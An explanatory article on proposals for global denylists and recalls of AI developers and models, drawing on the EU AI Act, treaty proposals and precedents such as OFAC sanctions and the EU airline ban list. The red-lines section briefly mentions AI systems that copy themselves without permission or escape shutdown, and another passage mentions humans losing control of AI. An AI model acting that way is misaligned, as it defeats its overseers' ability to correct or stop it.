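# Global denylists and recalls for AI developers and deployers who breach safety rules

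## What do a denylist and a recall mean for AI?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a denylist is a published list of organisations or models that others must not deal with, or may deal with only under certain conditions. A recall is a measure to retrieve, disable or withdraw a model that people already use. Both are possible ways to penalise a company that trains or uses AI in breach of a safety rule, or to stop the danger it creates. Governments have long kept lists of sanctioned banks and ordered recalls of faulty cars. As of December 2026, there is no global list of AI safety violators, and no international authority can order the recall of an AI model.

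A denylist affects an organisation's future dealings, while a recall applies to copies of a model, which are unusual things to have to retrieve. The two measures are easy to confuse because either may lead a company to sell less AI.

### Models, weights and the people who hold them

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that set these strengths are the model's weights. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe training as a long series of corrections, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by their account, but the result is a set of files, and anyone with those files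 and enough computing power can run the model.

A carmaker can count the cars it has sold, but copies of a model's weights are harder to count because people can make them exactly and cheaply. Every copy carries whatever defect training left in the original. A model with such a defect, whether it comes from unlawful data, a planted behaviour or a trait inherited from another model, is called a contaminated model. People also build new models from old ones, either by training the weights further on their own data (fine-tuning) or by training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" (distillation). Deleting the original model does not affect these derivative models.

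A model is also different from the products that use it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. An order against one application can leave the same model running in many others.

A developer is an organisation that trains a model. A deployer uses a model in its own operations or services, as a hospital does when it sorts referral letters with software it has bought. One company can be both. The European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, uses the somewhat broader term "provider" instead of developer. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, this includes a company that has someone else develop a model and then markets it under its own name, even free of charge. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight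 AI Risk Management Framework* that, under the EU's code of practice, a company that alters another's model also becomes a provider once the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Anyone seeking to penalise a breach must therefore first establish which company was responsible for it.

How much a recall can achieve depends mostly on where the weights are. A hosted model's weights stay on servers that its provider controls, so the provider can correct the model for every user at once or switch it off. Anyone can download, copy and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues point out that a correction then works only if the people running the copies choose to install it. They call open release one-directional because a company cannot close weights it has published. Some control remains over the sites from which people download models,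 such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, but the original's restrictions on use do not reliably survive there when somebody uploads an altered version.

Some releases fall in between. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. It then widened access, and finally released the full weights. Until it released the weights, the company could still have changed its mind.

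### Denylists, allowlists and licences

Computer security already uses similar lists. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the word "blocklist" (formerly "blacklist") for a documented list of specific elements that a policy decision blocks. These elements might be email addresses on a network, while an AI denylist would name companies or models. Customers and intermediaries would do the blocking. Intermediaries are the businesses that others depend on to build or sell AI: cloud providers, chip sellers, model-hosting sites, app stores and banks.

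An allowlist covers entities known to be benign and approved for use, according to NIST's *whitelist* entry, and it excludes everything else. A company that no official has reviewed may trade under a denylist until an authority lists it, but under an allowlist it must wait for approval. A denylist is therefore much easier on newcomers, and the authority has to show why a name belongs on it. However, a listing usually comes late, because somebody has to commit a breach and somebody else has to discover it first.

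A licence is permission that an authority gives one applicant before an activity starts, usually with conditions. Taking away a company's licence can hurt it about as much as putting it on a denylist, but only where a licensing system exists. The United States has no such system for frontier models, the most capable AI models. *Check Before Launch*, a policy paper from the US think tank Third Way, says the country vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, while vetting is voluntary for powerful AI models.

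A denylist goes further than a register of breaches. Someone who reads in a register that a developer skipped a required test can still decide whether to keep buying from it. Listing, the official decision to put a name on a denylist, removes at least part of that choice, and delisting restores it.

### Recall and withdrawal in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes recalls from withdrawals. In the European Commission's text of Article 3, a recall is any measure meant to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use once deployers already have it. A withdrawal is any measure meant to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. The 2026 amendments to the Act left both definitions unchanged, as the consolidated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

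The wording has some consequences that are easy to miss:

- A measure counts as a recall because of its aim. An order that reaches half the copies is still a recall, just a poor one.
- Both definitions concern AI *systems*. The Act defines "general-purpose AI model" separately, and neither the recall definition nor the withdrawal definition mentions it. (The Commission has other powers over models.)
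- A recall concerns systems that deployers have, and the Act's "deployer" excludes a person using AI for private, non-professional purposes. On a literal reading, a copy on somebody's home computer falls outside the definition unless deployers have the system too.
- Giving a system away does not by itself put it beyond a withdrawal. Supply in the course of a commercial activity counts as making it available on the market, whether or not anyone pays.

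The difference between withdrawal and recall is smaller for hosted models than for downloadable weights. A provider that runs a model on its own servers supplies it afresh with every request, so stopping its responses ends both supply and use. The provider could also turn away new customers and keep serving existing ones, which would be a withdrawal alone. If the weights can be downloaded, the developer can take the files off its website in a minute, but every copy already downloaded keeps working.

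### Penalising an organisation and removing a model

Suppose a company called Larkfield makes a model that sorts referral letters in 400 hospitals, each of which runs its own copy. Inspectors discover that Larkfield falsified a safety test, and the authorities put it on a denylist. Hospitals may then no longer sign new contracts with Larkfield, and cloud providers may not rent it servers to train its next model. The hospitals keep using their existing 400 copies, which may work well.

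Now suppose Larkfield tested honestly, and a year later a doctor notices that the model keeps marking urgent letters as routine. The regulator orders a recall. All 400 hospitals switch the model off, and Larkfield, which broke no rule, sells them a repaired version in the spring.

Either measure can apply without the other, and each needs its own grounds. Listing a developer or deployer requires a finding about its conduct. A regulator can order a recall because the model is dangerous, whoever is to blame, or because a company built it unlawfully.

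An authority may want both a listing and a recall, but the two can conflict. If the listing forbids all dealings with Larkfield and makes no exception for repairs, the hospitals cannot accept the repair that would make the recall bearable. A listing can also act as an unannounced recall. If Larkfield had hosted the model on rented servers, the cloud provider might have ended the contract because of the listing, and 400 hospitals would have lost the service even though no official had decided that the model was unsafe.

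*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on how courts and regulators can halt AI systems, describes a US order that both restricted a company and required it to delete models. The order barred the company from using facial recognition in its shops, pharmacies and online retail platforms for five years. It also gave the company 45 days to delete the photographs and videos it had collected for facial recognition, along with any models or algorithms derived from them. The order was not a denylist, because everyone else remained free to deal with the company. The article identifies verification as the main difficulty with such orders, because the proof of deletion is the company's own sworn statement.

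Governments also restrict AI companies and models on national-security grounds, which can look like a penalty or a recall from outside. In June 2026 the US government directed the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models after a report that someone had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Users lost the models as they would have in a recall, but the government had ordered a restriction on access, not a punishment for breaking a safety rule.

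### The ladder of enforcement

Exclusion and recall are severe measures, and regulators seldom begin with them. The usual model of how regulators proceed is the "enforcement pyramid", which the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in 1992. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, a study of how people react to this style of regulation, describes it as a ladder of sanctions in which officials start with persuasion, escalate if that fails, and use coercion only as a last resort. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, sees strong evidence that graduated responses work better than punishing every violation alike. It wants the law to let inspectors choose anything from a warning to the heaviest sanctions, depending on the seriousness of the breach and the offender's record.

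For AI, the ladder might look like this.

| Step | What the authority does | What happens to copies already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells the organisation to correct a fault | Nothing |
| Publication of a breach | Names the organisation and the rule it broke | Nothing, unless users react |
| Fine | Takes money | Nothing |
| Restriction | Limits who may use a model, or for what | Some uses stop |
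| Withdrawal | Stops further supply | Downloaded copies keep running |
| Recall | Orders holders to return, disable or stop using the model | They stop, as far as holders comply |
| Exclusion | Puts the organisation on a denylist | Nothing directly, though a hosted model may lose its servers |

The order is only a rough guide. Warnings, fines and exclusion form a sequence for dealing with an organisation that will not comply, and it makes sense to escalate them one step at a time. Withdrawal and recall form a separate sequence, based on how dangerous the model is. A regulator who learns that a model gives lethal medical advice has no reason to go through the fines first. A developer with a long record of hiding test results may deserve exclusion even if none of its current models needs to be removed.

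Open-weight models cause a further difficulty, because escalating sanctions work only if there is time to escalate. There mostly is for a hosted model, which can still be shut down after several warnings. Once a developer has published the weights, a recall is largely impossible. Tse and colleagues accept this in their own scheme, saying that if a model turns out to be unacceptably risky after open release, mitigation has to shift to the wider ecosystem because nobody can reverse the release. This is a fairly strong argument for applying the firm measures before publication when a model is both open and dangerous, even though that means acting on tests and forecasts rather than observed harm.

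### What exists internationally

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The proposed tasks do not include blacklisting companies or recalling models. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the statement is not binding and that the United States, China, Britain and France are not among its 22 signatories. The UN also has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which next meets in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes it as a forum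 for reaching common understandings, so it cannot order anyone to switch off a model.

Enforcement therefore rests with national governments and the EU, and many of the bodies that know most about AI models have no power to act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the two AI superpowers, found eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI. Only one of them, the European AI Office, can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, has no enforcement powers.

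A global denylist would also need a common safety rule that applied to everyone it might list. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares open-weight AI across the EU, the United States, China and Britain, found large differences in safety practice between developers and between jurisdictions, and no commonly adopted standards. A developer could break one country's rules while complying fully with another's.

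## Who has proposed them, and in what form?

No published proposal appears to set out, in those terms, a public global denylist of AI safety violators or a worldwide recall of contaminated models. People have proposed the parts separately: trade rules that shut out countries with weak oversight, powers to pause training or block a model's release, and rules that keep unsafe suppliers out of government contracts. These parts do not fit together especially well, because most international proposals would act against states or stop development in general, while most national ones would stop individual models. Few cover what should happen to a particular company that broke a rule.

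Sutcliffe (2023), in *Large language models don’t need a pause on research*, called for an immediate product recall of large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after watching a talk about their dangers. That demand covered a whole class of products, while a recall normally concerns one product with a known fault. Blacklists have received more academic attention. Packin and Jabotinsky (2024) analysed blacklisting as a regulatory tool in the *American University Law Review*, distinguishing it from a ban and examining both its explicit and implicit sanctions.

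### Shutting out countries with weak oversight

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, designed an exclusion scheme in some detail, but it would exclude countries, not companies. It would work roughly like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards and set up an International AI Organization.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them. Countries that pass receive a certificate.
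3. Participating countries ban imports of products whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries.
4. They can also stop exporting AI models and specialised chips to those countries.

Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee air safety but does not close airspace itself. US regulators can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short. The AI organisation would likewise issue certificates and leave exclusion to its members' trade laws.

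Trager and colleagues chose to certify countries rather than companies, partly to protect trade secrets. Countries with leading AI companies would not want foreign inspectors in their laboratories, so national regulators would deal with the companies instead. A government too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for it.

However, the penalty can fall on the wrong company. Suppose Larkfield, the invented maker of referral-letter software from the previous section, tests its models carefully, but its government lets the national AI regulator run out of staff. The country loses its certificate, and hospitals abroad cannot buy Larkfield's next version. A careless rival in a certified country can keep selling until its own regulator catches it. Trager and colleagues compare certification to the "black" and "grey" lists that the Financial Action Task Force,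 an intergovernmental body, keeps of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

The scheme would apply to individual companies through national licences. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a certified country would require licences for models whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. Data centres could not provide computing power to an unlicensed AI company. This is an allowlist, but a company that lost its licence would be cut off from computing power much as if it were on a denylist.

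The scheme also addresses a common weakness of sanctions, which is that every country would prefer others to bear the burden of imposing them. A country could obtain a certificate only if it had already written the trade restrictions into its own law. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would have to organise themselves to avoid it. Trager and colleagues admit that this version would be harder to launch and could unravel if a key market left.

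Some problems remain even if every member is sincere. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips more easily than a file, and Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to evolve to deal with software. An import ban would not affect copies people had already downloaded. It is also unclear who would run the organisation. The great powers broadly agree about aviation safety, but their interests diverge on AI, so the organisation could be a UN agency, an independent non-profit body or a public-private partnership.

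### Pausing or prohibiting development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes intervening earlier, while a company is still building a model. Under its treaty, development above a set threshold of computing power would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Those risks include humans losing control of AI, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*.

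A developer could follow every rule and still have to pause because of what the auditors found, so a pause of this kind is not necessarily a punishment. Many of the institutes would also need powers they do not have. Britain's, for example, cannot currently enforce anything.

The threshold determines who can face a pause, and proposals differ on where to set it. They usually measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation begins anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could build models. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would prohibit all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is two and a half times the level at which the EU's AI Act starts to treat a model as a possible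 systemic risk, though the Act still lets companies build such models.

Somebody also has to judge whether a model above the threshold is dangerous, and the available tests are not very good at this. Scholefield and colleagues cite Britain's AI Security Institute, which says that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also describe a disagreement about who should have to prove what:

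- The researcher Luca Righetti starts from the assumption that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. A model that lacks a dangerous skill in tests is probably safe in that respect, but one that has it may be harmless in practice, since answering biology questions is a long way from helping a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore recommends tests that would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of what novices can do with the model's help.
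- Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil put the burden on developers, who would have to supply "affirmative evidence of safety".

Putting the burden of proof on developers is defensible for a pause, because the aim is to prevent harm and the developer can resume once it has the evidence, but it is a poor basis for a denylist of violators. A company may be unable to prove its model safe because nobody knows how, and it would be unfair to publish its name next to that of a company that falsified its tests.

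Some researchers want to prohibit the most advanced AI altogether. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, offers sample text for an agreement to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans. Its drafters say they are not policymakers and the text is an illustration. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, outlines a similar plan, which draws on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit. An international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. Responses to a violation could include sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure, which are much more severe than a denylist.

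Advocates of such a ban have also suggested "do-not-assist" rules, which would forbid people and firms in member countries from helping a prohibited project. These rules are close to a denylist, but chip sellers would still need a list, or some other way to find out which projects they must not help.

Researchers have studied how to detect violations more than how to respond to them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), for example, leaves how nations should react to a breach for separate work.

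### Red lines and emergency brakes

In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, urging governments to reach a binding international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do. More than 300 prominent figures, including 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners, and 90 organisations signed it, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). The call's website, *Red Lines*, carries supporting statements from computer scientists including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio.

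The call sets out three pillars that any treaty should have: a clear list of prohibitions, verification that others can audit, and an independent body to oversee implementation. Penalties are not among them. The list of possible prohibitions is relevant to recalls because it includes systems that nobody could immediately shut down after losing control of them. A ban on such systems would almost require every powerful model to be recallable, and it is hard to see how the developer of a powerful open-weight model could comply.

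Red lines can apply to what people do with AI or to how the AI itself behaves. An essay on the OECD's AI policy website also draws this distinction, which affects who would face a sanction. If mass surveillance is illegal, the obvious offender is the deployer that carries it out, whereas the developer is responsible if the law forbids models that copy themselves without permission.

In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, proposes a UN-centred system for responding quickly to potentially catastrophic risks. Countries would jointly suspend hazardous research, restrict flows of money and technology, or halt dangerous deployments. Together, these measures would do much of what a denylist and a recall would do. The report cites the World Health Organization's emergency committees as a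 precedent, but its recommendation does not specify who would declare an AI emergency or how a company could contest it.

For ordinary breaches, the same report relies on the reputation of states. Regular public assessments would show which countries kept their commitments, so ignoring or abandoning the rules would do more damage to a country's reputation. Companies would have to disclose information and accept audits.

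The report also opposes the kind of exclusion that Trager and colleagues propose. It says that export controls, "technological blockades" and access standards set by small groups of countries fragment cooperation. Yet Trager and colleagues expect that their scheme may have to begin with such a group. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-authored one report and co-led the other, so the two groups have at least some contact.

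*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) made an earlier proposal that goes further than halting particular deployments. It called for a "symmetric international off-switch" for AI systems, which countries including the United States, Britain and China would establish together. This is about as close as anyone has come to proposing a global recall power, although it covers AI systems in general rather than a single contaminated model.

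### Powers for national governments

Proposals for national law are more modest and more concrete. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and Korinek, 2023), an early discussion of how a government might enforce safety standards, raised the options of publicly naming developers that do not comply and denying them access to the market. Together, these measures would roughly amount to a national denylist. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) suggested creating a register of the most sophisticated models and making it illegal to use unregistered ones.

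A government can also exclude a company by refusing to buy from it. The OECD's *Advocacy Group Urges US to Screen AI Models for Security Risks* (2026) summarises a proposal from the US group Americans for Responsible Innovation that advanced models undergo a security review before release, and that companies whose models fail receive no government contracts. This resembles debarment, a ban on receiving contracts from a government or development bank, but it depends on a model's test result rather than on misconduct. An honest developer with a dangerous model could therefore be denied government contracts, though private customers could still deal with it.

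Anthropic has proposed some of the broadest powers, to which it would itself be subject. On 10 June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas of risk, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company's accompanying framework would let governments block dangerous models and fine violators in proportion to their global revenue.

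The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that a legal power to switch models off would apply fully only to hosted models with closed weights. It also recommends exempting academic research and small developers.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* suggests that the United States outlaw open-weight models that fail a safety assessment, which would in effect create a denylist of models. Most people get such models from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. The article predicts that a ban would push the files underground, where they would be as unattractive to ordinary companies as stolen credit cards. Foreign hosts and users would remain out of reach, so it recommends international cooperation, particularly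 with China.

Brookings' *From bans to recalls* makes a narrower proposal, which treats recall as a routine tool for companion bots, the chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners. It proposes requiring approval before these bots go on sale, as with medicines, mainly to protect children. It calls recall the most urgent tool because many of the bots are already on the market, and a new approval requirement would come too late for them.

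The main schemes compare as follows.

| Proposal | Who or what it targets | Who decides | What follows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Countries | A new international organisation | Loss of trade in AI and chips | Careful companies suffer for their government's failings |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Development above a computing threshold | A network of AI safety institutes | A pause | Tests cannot yet show that a model is safe |
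| Scher | Violators of a ban on superintelligence | An international body monitors; who orders the response is less clear | Sanctions, up to destruction of infrastructure | Telling dangerous work from harmless work |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Prohibited uses and behaviours | Governments, with an independent oversight body | Prohibition | No penalty among its three pillars |
| World Internet Conference | Dangerous research and deployments | Countries acting jointly under the UN | Suspension and financial restrictions | Nobody has the stated job of declaring an emergency |
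| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Companies whose models fail a review | The US government | No government contracts | Private customers can still buy |
| Anthropic's June framework | Dangerous models, and companies that break the rules | National governments | Blocked models and fines | Little hold over weights already published |
| Tech Policy Press | Open-weight models that fail an assessment | The US government | A ban that reaches US hosting sites and cloud providers | Hosts abroad |

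## How do financial sanctions and similar public lists shut an organisation out?

Few of the proposals in the previous section explain how a ban on dealing with a company would reach the bank clerk or cloud salesperson who has to turn it away. Governments solved this problem long ago for financial sanctions by penalising anyone under their authority who deals with a listed name, so private businesses do most of the enforcement. Development banks, aviation regulators and the governments that fight money laundering also keep lists, but these differ considerably in whom they name and who must act on them.

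### The US sanctions list

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List. It contains thousands of names of people and organisations, as well as some of their aircraft and ships, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026).

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a US appeals court opinion, traces how the power to list passes from Congress to OFAC. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, and then freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. The president issues an order describing whom to target and delegates the power to the Treasury, which delegates it to OFAC. OFAC officials choose the names without needing a judge's approval, though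 a listed party can petition or sue afterwards. Because the Act deals with foreign threats, it would be an awkward basis for listing an American AI developer for skipping a safety test.

OFAC can list people for their conduct, for their status, such as being a close relative of someone already listed, or for a connection, such as giving a listed group material support. A denylist of safety violators would need to cover conduct and perhaps connections, but there seems to be no good reason to list violators' relatives.

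An entry on the list helps a stranger recognise the listed party. The entry for the software developer Roman Semenov, which OFAC (2025) printed in an official notice, gives aliases, a city, a date of birth, a passport number, email addresses and digital wallet addresses. It ends with a short code identifying the sanctions programme, but does not describe what Semenov did. The reasons are usually in the Treasury's press release, but a bank can comply without reading them.

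The duty to comply covers US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, everyone inside the United States, and companies incorporated there, including their foreign branches. A bank that finds a listed customer typically does the following:

1. Its software compares customers and payments with the list and flags a possible match.
2. An employee checks whether the match is real, using details such as the date of birth.
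3. If it is, the bank moves the money to a separate account that earns interest. The customer still owns the money but cannot use it.
4. The bank reports the freeze to OFAC within 10 business days, and again every year for as long as it holds the property.

OFAC can penalise people for breaking the rules even if they had no way of knowing that they were doing so, which lawyers call strict liability. As of January 2025, the maximum civil penalty under the 1977 Act was $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. OFAC does not strictly require anyone to buy screening software, but it may set a lower penalty for a company that had a sensible compliance programme, so the software is useful even when it misses somebody. OFAC may also halve the starting figure for a company that reports its own violation.

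Strict liability is a large part of why the list works, but it also makes banks overcautious, because wrongly accepting a customer may bring a large penalty and wrongly refusing one loses only an account. As a result, banks can refuse people who merely share a name with a listed person. OFAC suggests that these people show the bank a screenshot of OFAC's search results together with their official identification.

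Foreign banks also have reasons to screen. OFAC forbids them to cause an American to break the rules, and it can impose secondary sanctions, which penalise foreigners for their own dealings with listed parties. These sanctions sometimes cut off a foreign bank's accounts at American banks, which it needs to make payments in dollars. A list made under one country's law therefore has effects in most places where people want dollars. An AI denylist would need a comparable bottleneck, because foreigners could ignore a list published by a country without one.

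OFAC also issues licences that permit otherwise forbidden dealings. A general licence covers anyone who meets its conditions, without an application, while a specific licence covers particular transactions by a named applicant. A general licence for safety repairs, published on the day of the listing, would let hospitals accept Larkfield's repair to its referral-letter model.

### Companies that a listed person owns

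To stop listed people from avoiding sanctions by trading through a company with a different name, OFAC also treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it. The same freeze and ban then apply to the company, even if its own name is not on the list. Since its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), OFAC has added together the stakes of all blocked owners. In one of OFAC's examples, two blocked persons who each own 25% of a company are enough to block it, even if they have nothing to do with each other.

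Indirect ownership is less intuitive. Suppose OFAC lists two investors, Ardent and Bexley, who own shares in several AI companies.

| Company | Owners | Share held by blocked owners | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | Ardent 30%, Bexley 20%, staff 50% | 30% + 20% = 50% | Yes |
| Larkfield Cloud | Larkfield 50%, a pension fund 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Northgate | Ardent 49%, its founders 51% | 49% | No |
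| Northgate Chips | Northgate 100% | 0% | No |

The rule applies separately at each step of the ownership chain, and only a company's blocked status carries over to the next. Larkfield is itself a blocked person, so its entire 50% stake in Larkfield Cloud counts, even though Ardent and Bexley's economic share of Larkfield Cloud is only 25% (half of Larkfield's half). Ardent's economic share of Northgate Chips is much larger, at 49%, but that company is not blocked because its only owner is not blocked.

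It also applies only downwards. If OFAC listed Larkfield Cloud alone, Larkfield would remain free to trade, and so would the pension fund.

Owners can try to avoid the 50% threshold by selling just enough shares to fall below it. If Bexley sold 1% of Larkfield to a stranger before the listing, the blocked share would fall to 49% and neither Larkfield company would be blocked. OFAC accepts genuine sales, but its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) warns that a transfer on paper does not free property from sanctions if the blocked person keeps an interest in it. It describes an oligarch who gave a private jet to a trust for his wife and kept flying in it, and a drug-trafficking company that reincorporated under a new name with new nominal owners. Signs of a sham include a price no independent buyer would have paid, and a sale shortly before or after the listing. Once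 property is blocked in the United States, the owner cannot transfer it without OFAC's permission.

The law firm Davis Polk objects that this guidance undermines the rule it is meant to protect. The 50% test concerned ownership alone, so anyone could apply it using a share register, and a company that a listed person controlled with a 40% stake was not automatically blocked. Under the new guidance, a bank also has to consider who really makes the decisions and who benefits. Davis Polk points out that rich people put assets in trusts for ordinary reasons, that honest sales also tend to happen around the time a person is listed, and that OFAC gives no example of how a bank could satisfy itself that a suspicious-looking sale was genuine.

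This reduces clarity, but the largest penalty in the guidance was for a clear violation. In June 2025 OFAC imposed about $216 million on GVA Capital, a San Francisco investment firm, for managing a listed oligarch's money through his nephew and failing to comply with a subpoena. OFAC said the firm knew that the oligarch was blocked and that the nephew was a front.

An AI denylist could not rely on ownership alone, because a listed developer's researchers could take the model weights and training data to a new company in which the old owners hold no shares.

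### United Nations lists

The UN Security Council can make a list binding on nearly every country. Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it order measures short of armed force, and Article 25 commits members to carry out its decisions. A resolution sets up a sanctions regime, such as the one against Al-Qaida and the Islamic State group, and a committee of all 15 Council members manages the list. A government proposes a person or organisation and submits a statement of the case for listing them. The committee decides by consensus, so one objection can stop a listing. The usual consequences are an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo.

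The UN cannot freeze a bank account itself. Each member country has to give a UN listing force in its own law, and the listed organisation can move its money in the meantime. The EU does this through regulations that apply directly in all its member countries. Under international standards on terrorist financing, governments should freeze assets "without delay", ideally within hours of a UN listing. A country can act that quickly only if listings take effect automatically under its law.

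The consensus rule would be a serious obstacle to an AI denylist modelled on the Security Council's sanctions lists. The United States and China sit on every sanctions committee as permanent members of the Council, and either could keep its own developers off the list. The Council's lists have the widest legal reach, but they can include only names that no committee member wants to protect.

### World Bank debarment

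The World Bank lends governments money for projects such as roads and hospitals. To keep that money from dishonest contractors, it can debar a company for fraud, corruption, collusion, coercion or obstructing an investigation. The Bank's investigators present their evidence to a Suspension and Debarment Officer, who recommends a sanction if the evidence is sufficient. If the company contests the case, a Sanctions Board decides it. The test is whether misconduct is more likely than not, which is well below the standard for a criminal conviction. The starting point is a debarment of at least three years, which the Bank lifts only once the company has met certain conditions, such as introducing a proper compliance programme.

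The public list gives the company's name and country, the period and the grounds. Debarment is much narrower than an OFAC listing because it does not affect the company's bank accounts or private customers.

A company debarred by one development bank could once seek work from another. In April 2010 the World Bank and the African, Asian, European and Inter-American development banks closed most of this gap with the Agreement for Mutual Enforcement of Debarment Decisions. Each bank enforces another's debarment if it is public, lasts more than a year, and came within ten years of the misconduct. The debarment must also rest on the bank's own findings, not merely on a national court's decision. Any bank can opt out of a particular case for legal or institutional reasons.

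The agreement was possible partly because the banks had already adopted common definitions of fraud, corruption, coercion and collusion in 2006, so they could enforce each other's decisions without repeating the investigations. AI regulators don't yet have comparable shared definitions. If they did, cross-debarment would probably be the easiest of these arrangements to imitate, since it needs no new world body and each institution gives up only a little discretion.

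### The black and grey lists

The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, and teams of assessors check how well each country meets them. It names countries on two public lists, which it revises three times a year. Trager and colleagues used these lists as a comparison for their certification scheme.

A country on the grey list has serious weaknesses but has agreed to a plan and a timetable for correcting them. The Task Force asks its members to take the listing into account when they assess risk, but does not ask for extra checks on business with the country. It does call for extra checks when a country is on the black list, and in the worst cases for countermeasures, such as limits on financial dealings with the country. Myanmar joined Iran and North Korea on the black list in October 2022.

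National laws and banks' own caution make the lists effective, although no treaty gives the Task Force power over banks. Even a careful bank in a grey-listed country may face awkward questions from partners abroad because of its government's failings.

### The EU's list of banned airlines

The EU Air Safety List is the closest precedent for a denylist of unsafe AI developers, because it publicly bans companies for failing safety standards. In January 2004 a charter plane operated by the Egyptian company Flash Airlines crashed into the Red Sea, killing all 148 people on board, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had banned Flash Airlines in 2002 after finding safety problems, but the airline could still fly to France, and its passengers had no easy way to learn of the Swiss ban. Regulation 2111/2005 replaced separate national bans with a common EU list, first published in March 2006.

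The European Commission decides who goes on it, with the help of a committee of experts from member countries. The regulation's common criteria cover three kinds of evidence:

- verified evidence of serious safety deficiencies at the airline, for instance from inspections of its aircraft at European airports;
- the airline's inability or unwillingness to correct them;
- the inability or unwillingness of its home authority to supervise it properly.

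The European Commission can ban an airline without proving that it meant any harm or waiting for a crash. It must consider at least every three months whether the list of banned airlines needs updating. In an emergency, one member country can ban an airline from its own territory at once, and the Commission then considers whether to extend the ban to the whole EU.

Airlines in Annex A of the list may not operate in the EU at all, while those in Annex B may do so under conditions, such as using only particular aircraft. Because the ban concerns unsafe flying, a banned airline may still be able to sell flights to Europe if it hires a plane and crew from an airline that is not banned. An AI regulator could similarly let a listed developer keep its customers if it served them with another company's approved model.

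Airports and airlines must tell passengers about the list. If an airline is listed after someone has booked and the flight is cancelled as a result, the passenger is entitled to a refund or another route. People who deal with a listed AI developer would need similar protection, since they would lose the service.

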